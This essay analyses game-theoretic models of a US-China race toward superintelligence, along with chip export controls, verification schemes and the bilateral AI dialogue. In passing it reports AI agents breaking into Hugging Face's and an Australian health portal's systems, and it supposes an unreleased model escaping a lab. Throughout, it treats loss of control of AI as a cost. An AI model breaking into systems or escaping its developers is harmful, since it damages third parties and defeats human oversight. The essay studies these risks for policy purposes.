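When two states are evenly matched, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The table gives A's expected payoffs, calculated from the paper's formulas.

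| Cost of uncontrolled AI (C) | Both pause | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When the harm is 1, A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When it is 3, A does best by copying B, as in a Stag Hunt. When it is 10, A does better by pausing, even if B races.

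The general rule depends on q, the chance that a state would lose if both chose the same policy. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))q − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)q − 1.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, these thresholds are about 5.2q − 1 and 19.7q − 1. Roussel and colleagues identify four possible "worlds". In "preemption", both states race. In "trust", they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In "subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. In "safe harmony", both pause.

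| Cost of uncontrolled AI (C) | Evenly matched | Leader has a 70% chance | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | preemption | preemption | subversion |
| 2 | trust | preemption | subversion |
| 4 | trust | trust | safe harmony |
| 10 | safe harmony | safe harmony | safe harmony |

Roussel and colleagues say that racing is dominant near parity, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If a state pauses while an equally matched rival races, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent. A leader's chance falls only from 90 to 67 per cent. Because the leader loses less by pausing, it pauses against a trailing rival that races once C is about 1, while an equally matched state does so only when C reaches 8.9.

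But their formulas also show that the two states can most easily agree to pause when they are exactly even. At a cost of 2, equals can sustain a mutual pause, but a laggard with a 30 per cent chance of winning would race. Racing against a cautious leader would raise that chance to 66 per cent, and since the laggard endangers everyone only if it wins, it takes on less risk than an equal would. A moderate lead is therefore the worst case at this cost, because the laggard wants to race and the leader is not secure enough to stay cautious if it does.

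### What a smaller prize does

States gain less by winning the race if the loser keeps more. For evenly matched states, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 cuts the minimum C at which both can pause from 1.6 to 0.8. When W is below about 0.39, both can pause even if C is zero, because the 15 per cent chance of ruining the prize outweighs what they would gain by winning more often.

The doubts about a decisive strategic advantage suggest a lower W. If the loser still has a nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack, it keeps its independence and much of what it had before, so W should be well below 1. The common claim that the race is too important to lose assumes that W is near 1.

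Sensitivity to gaps has the opposite effect. The paper's states care only about their own payoffs, but the model is easy to combine with Snidal's formula. With W at 1, a sensitive state minds losing 1 + r times as much and counts the shared disaster as only C(1 − r). For equals, the value of C needed for a mutual pause rises from 1.6 at r = 0 to 5.8 at r = 0.5 and 18 at r = 0.8. At r = 1, no value is high enough. Concern about relative gains can therefore block a pause even when both governments accept that racing is dangerous.

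### The risk figure and the number of players

The 15 per cent is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys but not calculated from them. In those surveys, the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers give at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes about as bad. The researchers were not estimating the risk of a race between two states, which could be higher.

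The figure also sets both the danger of racing and the speed that racing brings. Two equal states can both pause once C reaches 2.9 if the figure is 5 per cent, or 0.8 if it is 25 per cent. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk but brought as much speed as in the original example, C would have to reach 6.8. Whether a pause is rational therefore depends heavily on how much speed a state gains for a given amount of danger, which nobody has measured.

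Higher uncertainty (σ) makes pausing easier in the model. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold for equally matched states from 1.6 to 0.8, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. σ is better read as doubt about who will win, because one of the two states always wins in the paper's formulas. The paper itself describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

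Roussel and colleagues consider two players realistic for now, because computing power and talent are so concentrated, and they expect a pause to be harder with more players. A rough extension of the model to three equal states points the same way. Racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 33 to 69 per cent, and C must be at least 2.5, up from 1.6 with two states, before each will pause alongside the others. This is the reverse of Snidal's result, because each extra state is another possible winner of the race.

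They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and new national safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but it does not show how any government would weigh a loss of control against winning, which is the comparison C represents.

### Whether fear of disaster can stop a race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a more hopeful conclusion by accepting two premises of those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are informed, rational and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that rivals would then have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control,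 and gaining such an advantage would require very rapid progress, which is when control is hardest. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman call the resulting situation a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing and race only if they expect others to. This is Roussel and colleagues' "trust" world, which covers values of C from 1.6 to 8.9 when states are equally matched. Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence would be all-powerful in war yet easy to control. It is weaker against a government that thinks the danger is small or expects to win too quickly for any rival to respond. The threat to democracy may also deter Washington more than Beijing.

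Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster does not slow a race that has already begun. The first state to deploy its system wins a prize but pays for the investment. If the system proves unsafe, both states suffer the same ruin. Each state faces that ruin whether it goes first or second, so the ruin does not affect its choice between the two.

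Suppose the prize is worth 30, the investment costs 10, ruin would mean a loss of 200 for each state, and the system is safe with probability 0.85. Going first is worth 0.85 × 30 − 0.15 × 200 − 10 = −14.5. Going second is worth −30, so each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens, here about 12 to 47, the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin were 400, the upper limit would rise to about 82 and the lower limit would stay the same, so a worse disaster makes more races irrational but doesn't deter states from racing.

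The result depends on what the state expects to happen if it waits. If neither state deploys, each gets zero, which is better than −14.5. A state that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too, so mutual restraint is as stable here as in the trust dilemma. Tan compares only going first with going second, which makes sense if the rival is certain to deploy at any moment. He presents this as the difference between his model and one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which players choose before the race begins and restraint is stable if a disaster would be harmful enough. Nuclear deterrence also differs from Tan's model, because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive.

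Tan has a stronger argument for the case where each state thinks its own system is safer. If A believes its system is safe with probability 0.85 and B's with probability 0.75, going first reduces A's expected loss from ruin by 20 when ruin is a loss of 200, and by 40 when it is a loss of 400. The more such a government fears disaster, the more reason it has to race, and two governments can each believe the other's system is less safe.

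Sharing the prize would eliminate the suicide region, but with the numbers above, the state that goes second would have to receive about 43 per cent of the winnings. Sharing is another way to lower W, though a leader that has outgrown its rivals could break its promise to share. Tan also suggests making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. A government can require this of companies, but no authority could enforce it when the developer is itself a government.

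### Danger that builds up over time

A model with a single choice between racing and pausing leaves out states' ability to speed up, slow down and respond to each other during a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far ahead the firm is.

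The firms race if the risk is low, keep pace with safety research if it is high, and may do either at intermediate levels. The pacing equilibrium exists only if pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. Pacing reduces each firm's growth by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 5 per cent a year. Patience also favours pacing, as it favoured cooperation in the tariff game.

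Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but one feature of the pacing strategy transfers badly to states. Under this strategy, a firm that is ahead of both its rival and safety research waits until either catches up, while the rival keeps developing at full speed. A firm can accept this for the sake of future profits, but a state worried about relative gains would see its lead disappear. The model also assumes that both sides can see where the limit of safety lies.

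*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why AI companies race. Each company bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, and each improves its chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving before the others. The second reason is purely a concern for relative gains, because if every company arrived a month earlier, no company's chance of winning would change.

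Gan's example covers three companies from when AI automates software engineering for AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the reduction, if it is done first. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent, but it falls to 44 per cent when racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. So relative position is a large part of the problem, but not clearly the larger part if the danger is moderate.

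These figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The common rule cuts research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, partly because the companies' payoffs exclude customer revenue and fall little with delay. The finding about unilateral restraint is more useful. If one company cuts research to that level, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

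### Verification and the gain from cheating

A rule that binds both states is worth little if one can break it unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that could prove what computations a chip had run, or block forbidden ones. In their model, keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each state. If one is caught cheating, the agreement collapses and an open race begins. Winning the race is worth U, while both losing it and catastrophe are worth zero. The agreement is stable when

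U × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the cheat wins) < 1.

With U at 1.5 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state gains from cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. Early detection matters because it keeps that chance close to 50 per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each month of undetected cheating adds 5 percentage points. The last two columns give the expected payoff from cheating, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.

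| Months until detection | Cheat's chance of winning | Payoff if winning is worth 1.5 | Payoff if winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 75% | 1.01 | 1.35 |
| 8 | 90% | 1.22 | 1.62 |

Inspectors have almost five months if winning is worth 1.5, but only about one month if it is worth 2. A higher risk of catastrophe gives them more time. If the chance is 33 per cent, they again have almost five months even when winning is worth 2. Cheating never pays if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/U, or one third when U is 1.5. (The paper's text gives this limit as 1/U, which matches its own condition only when U is 2.)

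Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by machines. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of zero, cheating becomes worthwhile at only a 68 per cent chance of winning, and inspectors have three and a half months instead of nearly five. A state that is already well ahead may also refuse to join. With an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race, its expected payoff would be 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal agreement, so the state that is behind would have to offer it better terms.

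Chips that block forbidden work may not be safer than chips that only report it. If one state found a way around the block, its rival would still be bound, and the cheating state's chance of winning could rise quickly. With reporting alone, both states keep computing power that they could immediately switch to a race.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that the time available for detection shrinks during a pause. In his example, each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a breakout if its rival doesn't respond in time. A country that advances secretly and has a probability p of being found out in time expects 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), so it keeps the agreement when p is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. At that threshold, the agreement deters cheating because a country would lose a lot if caught, even though cheating would succeed about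 68 per cent of the time.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Both countries keep adding chips, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, this would happen after almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, an agreement would be impossible from the start. If the follower began the pause with as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at that point, which suggests that an agreement is easier to police while the countries are unequal.

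Applying Snidal's formula to Gan's payoffs, which Gan does not do, shows how sensitivity to gaps affects this agreement. At r = 0.5, keeping the agreement is worth 1.25 and an open race 0.5. A successful breakout is worth 2.9, because the country left behind gets only 0.6. The chance of timely detection must now be at least 69 per cent. That takes three times as much monitoring, but neither country would pay for more than about 1.7 times as much. The agreement is possible at the outset only if r is below about 0.22. Gan's payoffs already give some value to controlling the outcome, so this calculation may count part of the same concern twice, but it shows that states sensitive to gaps need much better verification than others.

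Large-scale cheating is easier to detect. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors examine one chip in a thousand at random, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. But a state might need to alter only one chip to extract a powerful model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, claims that outsiders can detect a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but it relies on a single analysis for this. It also notes that researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

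Inspectors would also need to see what developers have built but not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its latest capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. But Tan warns that a state which learns that its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Inspections could also reveal military secrets, a risk that Gan's model leaves out.

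Detection deters cheating only if the other state can respond effectively. *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify a response. In Gan's example, the leader responds by restarting its own programme, and the time this takes reduces the time available for detection. Two years into the pause, a leader that needed four months to restart would have to discover the cheating within 1.7 months.

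## How states have acted in trade, security and AI

Governments usually have more than one reason for turning down a profitable deal, which makes theories about relative gains hard to test. In Snidal's formula, a state whose concern about relative gains falls entirely on its partner accepts a deal when its own gain, V, is greater than r times its partner's, W. A state that signs a deal worth 2 to itself and 10 to its partner must therefore have an r below 0.2, and one that refuses must have an r above 0.2. This inference fails if the government had another motive, such as protecting a favoured industry, so the useful cases are those in which different motives would have led to different decisions.

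### The Tokyo Round trade codes

Grieco looked for such a case in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990). The Tokyo Round, a set of trade negotiations that ended in 1979, produced several codes to limit trade barriers other than tariffs, such as purchasing rules that favour domestic suppliers. Grieco compared how well these codes worked between the United States and the European Community during the 1980s. Every code involved the same two partners, who expected to go on trading indefinitely and had committees to monitor compliance. If fear of cheating were the main obstacle to cooperation, the codes should have worked about equally well.

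The codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked fairly well, while those on government procurement and technical standards led to serious disputes. Grieco argued that the disputes arose because the Community feared the United States would gain more in those two areas.

This is stronger evidence against cheating as the main obstacle than it is for relative gains. The Community kept its telephone and electricity companies out of the procurement code, perhaps only to protect the European firms that supplied them. An offer to compensate for those firms' losses could have shown whether this was the motive, because the Community would have accepted it if it cared only about the losses but held out for more if it cared about the gap in gains.

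### American fears of Japan

By the late 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan was overtaking them in technology. Borrus and Zysman's *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* (1991) warned that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. Michael Mastanduno's article *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined whether such fears changed US policy in three industries.

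In 1989 the United States reopened an agreement with Japan to develop the FSX fighter aircraft, and obtained better terms for American firms and tighter limits on the technology Japan would receive. It also threatened trade sanctions to make Japan's government buy foreign satellites. But the White House declined to support an American industry in high-definition television, even though some officials and members of Congress feared falling behind. Mastanduno found concern about relative gains in all three cases, but that concern determined policy only for aircraft and satellites. For television, the administration's dislike of industrial policy outweighed it.

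Powell's condition on the cost of force does not explain this well, since nobody expected Japan to use its gains to attack the United States. Grieco's list explains it better because it includes falling relative power as a source of sensitivity. The television case also shows that a state's sensitivity isn't enough to predict its policy, which also depends on which officials decide and what else they believe.

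### Trade with military rivals

Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) examined trade between great powers that might soon fight each other, where concern about relative gains ought to be strongest. Liberman found that this concern restricted trade much less than realists would expect. Britain and Germany, for example, remained major trading partners until they went to war in 1914.

This fits Snidal's condition on the number of states, because Europe had several great powers before 1914 and a country that refused to trade with one rival would have fallen behind the others. During the Cold War, by contrast, when there were only two superpowers, the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, which restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1950.

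The comparison is not a clean test, because CoCom concentrated on goods with military uses, and the ease of turning gains into power may have mattered more than the number of great powers. CoCom's members shortened their lists of restricted goods in 1954 and 1958, while the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing. Powell's model would predict this, since a larger arsenal made war more costly and gaps in gains less important. But West European governments also wanted the trade, which could explain the shorter lists even if the cost of war had not changed.

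### Experiments

Experiments can separate motives that are mixed together in historical cases. In *Motivations for Choice* (2002), David Rousseau had participants choose between policies that brought different gains to their own country and to another. Their concern for relative gains varied with the situation he described and with their own beliefs about international politics. This supports Powell and Snidal's search for the conditions under which relative gains matter.

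Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017) ran a survey experiment on trade with a sample of Americans, varying which country gained or lost jobs. Some of those who saw trade as a competition preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. The choice had nothing to do with invasion, so people can care about relative gains without the fear that makes states care about them in Powell's model. However, the participants lost nothing by their choices, while a government that makes a similar choice may give up billions in exports. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what voters might reward than of what a defence ministry would do.

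### What different motives predict about AI

American and Chinese AI policies are a newer test. The predictions below are an attempt to state in advance what each motive would lead a government to do.

| Main motive | Policy on chip exports | Policy on reporting AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | cap the rival's total computing power, but sell chips that add little to it | hide incidents that reveal new capabilities |
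| Fear of cheating | sell where inspectors can check how buyers use the chips | share only if the other side's reports can be checked |
| Fear of misuse | restrict dangerous users and uses in any country | report accidents and crimes quickly |
| Commercial interest | sell widely, or block competitors | hide incidents that would hurt sales |
| Domestic politics | change course after scandals and elections | announce agreements at summits and neglect them afterwards |

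### Talk of winning

American officials often describe AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. The Trump administration named its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also quotes President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will stay ahead of China.

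Such statements are weak evidence of a high r, because they require no sacrifice and are useful in domestic politics. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Technology companies make the same argument. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for policies that speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals, and such policies would also benefit Meta.

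A government that believed its own talk would make some sacrifices at home, such as spending heavily to protect laboratories from theft, and would try to keep its experts. Rendall and colleagues see much less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race, and report that job cuts in early 2025 removed most of the federal employees working on AI. The clearest sign would be how officials respond when winning requires a rule that companies dislike, such as compulsory security standards. If they invoke China only when arguing against regulation, domestic politics explains their talk better than relative gains do.

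### American chip controls

Export controls are better evidence because they cost American companies sales. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim fits Grieco's formula, in which a state benefits from being ahead, better than it fits his description of states as defensive positionalists. Three weeks later, the Biden administration announced the first broad controls on AI chips.

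| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | stops sales of the best AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | adds weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits |
| January 2025 | limits sales to most other countries as well, under the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | stops sales to China of the H20, another weaker Nvidia chip |
| July 2025 | agrees to allow H20 sales again |
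| December 2025 | agrees to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue |
| November 2026 | restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

The November 2026 rule closes a gap in earlier controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them in other countries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia,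 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

A concern for relative gains would predict a cap on total computing power. Fear of misuse explains the cap less well, because AISI's simulated cyberattacks cost so little to run that a hacking group could probably do a lot of damage with far fewer than 750 chips. Fear of cheating explains why the United States enforces its limits through licences for the five countries, but not why it wants those limits.

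The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. These make money for Chinese companies but add little to China's military strength or AI research. Washington therefore seems to worry most about gains that convert easily into power, which fits Grieco's list and the conversion rate λ. The exemption also helps data centres that serve Chinese retailers, so commercial interest may have played some part.

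The United States also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which had divided the world into tiers and limited how many chips most countries could buy. It tightened the limits on China at the same time, so its concern is now more concentrated on China. In the terms used earlier, w has moved closer to 1 for China.

### Selling the second-best chip

Rendall and colleagues treat the loosening of controls as evidence that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture. But a state can care about relative gains and still sell some chips, so the H200 decision does not by itself show that money matters more. Suppose the United States would earn 2 from selling either of two chips, and China would gain 30 from the best chip and 10 from the second-best. With r at 0.1, the United States would refuse to sell the best chip, because 2 is less than 0.1 × 30 = 3, but would sell the other, because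 2 is more than 0.1 × 10 = 1. Any r between about 0.07 and 0.2 gives the same result.

The argument depends on the second-best chip adding little to what China could make for itself. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested otherwise. He said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that China's own chips were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. If he is right, the H200 gives China much that it could not otherwise have, and a government with a high r should not sell it. Commercial interest, or the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips, would then better explain the decision to sell.

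The frequent policy changes are also hard to explain by relative gains alone. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to resume them in July, though the balance of power cannot have changed much in three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July decision to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. This looks like an ordinary bargain in which a side payment overcame the government's reluctance.

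Domestic politics probably explains much of the timing in 2026. The Commerce Department issued the new rule, but its announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule also came just after a scandal at Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy, and after midterm elections in which the Republicans lost ground. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* expected Democrats to press for stricter controls in the new Congress. As in Mastanduno's cases, officials who share a worry about a rival can still disagree about whether to act on it.

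Companies' commercial interests also conflict. Nvidia wants to sell its chips, while Anthropic has supported tighter controls, which would also hold back some of its competitors.

The next few months could help separate these motives. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, and the public can comment on the new rule until 19 January. If the United States gives up the rule for modest purchases of farm goods, its r must be low, because it will have accepted a small V for a large W. If it refuses a generous offer after the scandal has faded, relative gains become a more likely explanation. If it relaxes the limits only as Chinese factories start making comparable chips, that would also fit a concern for relative gains, since American sales would then add less to China's strength.

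### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, because they find no obvious sign of it in what Chinese leaders publicly say or do. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created almost all of the story about such a race. Some of them may sincerely believe it, but the technology industry also gains from it. Rendall and colleagues compare this with past cases in which groups that stood to profit exaggerated a foreign threat.

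China's published plans mostly support this reading. In 2017 its government set a goal of making the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, with a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. A similar strategy follows from Ding's account of how states gain economic power. Chinese companies have also released many strong models for anyone to download, which would be odd in a race for a decisive lead.

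Others see more rivalry. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, presented superintelligence as a goal for the company. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that American officials accuse Chinese organisations of stealing technology on an industrial scale. Beijing also blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI agent tool, according to the same article, at a real cost to the would-be sellers.

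These facts are compatible with what Rendall and colleagues claim, because a state can care a lot about relative gains without racing to superintelligence. It might think factories and robots matter more, or that superintelligence is too far away to plan for. China's shortage of advanced chips makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a government that wanted to race but lacked the computing power might behave much like one that did not want to race. It would encourage adoption, let its companies publish models to win customers, and build up its chip industry.

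China's behaviour once it has more chips would be better evidence. If its government then concentrated them in one training project, hid the results and told companies to stop publishing their best models, relative gains would be a good explanation. If it kept spreading the chips among hospitals, factories and competing companies, the paper's conclusion would look much stronger. A ban on publishing would not be enough to show that relative gains were the motive, because fear of misuse could also lead to one. The ban would be stronger evidence if Beijing kept using the dangerous models in its own research and armed forces instead of withholding them from everyone.

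Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while the country tried to build its own chip industry. If these chips are as useful as he implies, China is giving up absolute gains. It may want to deny Nvidia revenue, help Huawei, or avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. China could achieve the last two aims by importing only the chips that Huawei cannot yet make. If it refused even those, and the refusal hurt Nvidia more than China, a concern for relative gains would be more plausible.

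Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that a race is under way. Their paper appeared in October 2026, before the United States restricted remote access to its chips. Beijing opposed the new rule and threatened countermeasures, which slightly weakens one reason for thinking that the two countries were not yet racing.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

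The same two governments have also tried to cooperate. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington.

On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day but called the dialogue the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised another exchange by November, while China promised it in November, according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

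In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the US-China dialogue on AI. According to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Six days later, the United States issued its new chip rule.

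Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, and did not mention chips. News reports from Shenzhen describe no separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity, or the leaders' meeting may have replaced the promised exchange.

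The incident channel has made less progress than the September announcements suggested. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described it as a mechanism the two sides had agreed in principle to explore, with its scope and operation still unclear. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. One likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Agents built with OpenAI's models have already broken into Hugging Face's systems and, according to Australia's government, an Australian health data portal.

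### Why the rivals can agree on this

A state can consistently share incident warnings while refusing to sell chips. Suppose a warning about a runaway agent saves each country 5 units of damage, but its details also reveal something about the sender's technology that is worth another 3 to the receiver. The sender gains 5 and the receiver gains 8, so the sender shares the warning if r is below 5/8, or about 0.63. With the earlier figures for the best chip, a state sells it only if r is below about 0.07. A state with r at 0.3 would therefore send the warning but refuse to sell the chip.

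For the same reason, the dialogue is weak evidence of how much either state cares about relative gains. A state accepts a deal with equal gains at any r below 1. There is also a precedent from a more dangerous rivalry. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither superpower wanted the other to lose control of a warhead.

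Fears of misuse and of accidents best explain the dialogue so far. Fear of misuse fits Bessent's remark about non-state actors and the kinds of incident that experts expect the channel to cover. But neither side has yet had to give up anything valuable. An agreement that kept dangerous models from criminals would require China to limit what its companies publish, and those companies could lose customers as a result. If Beijing accepted that risk, fear of misuse would be a much more convincing explanation.

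Fear of cheating has not prevented the agreement on military operations, even though an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer approved a drone attack or a machine chose it alone. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and little further cooperation followed. Governments may accept such promises because they already intend to keep humans in charge, or because their leaders need something to announce at a summit. Inviting the other side's officers to see how human approval works in practice would suggest a more serious commitment.

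Concern about relative gains would be more likely to limit what the two sides share than to stop them from talking. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by TAG24, suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That suggestion fits Grieco's view of links between issues better than the institutionalists'.

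An accident with an unreleased model would be the most informative test. Suppose such a model escaped from an American laboratory into a Chinese network, and the US government knew about it first. A quick, detailed warning would limit the damage but also show China what the model could do. If the US government warned China promptly about accidents with older models but kept quiet about this one, concern about relative gains would be a likely reason. The silence could also come from a company's wish to protect its reputation, but then the company would probably have hidden the accident from the US government too.
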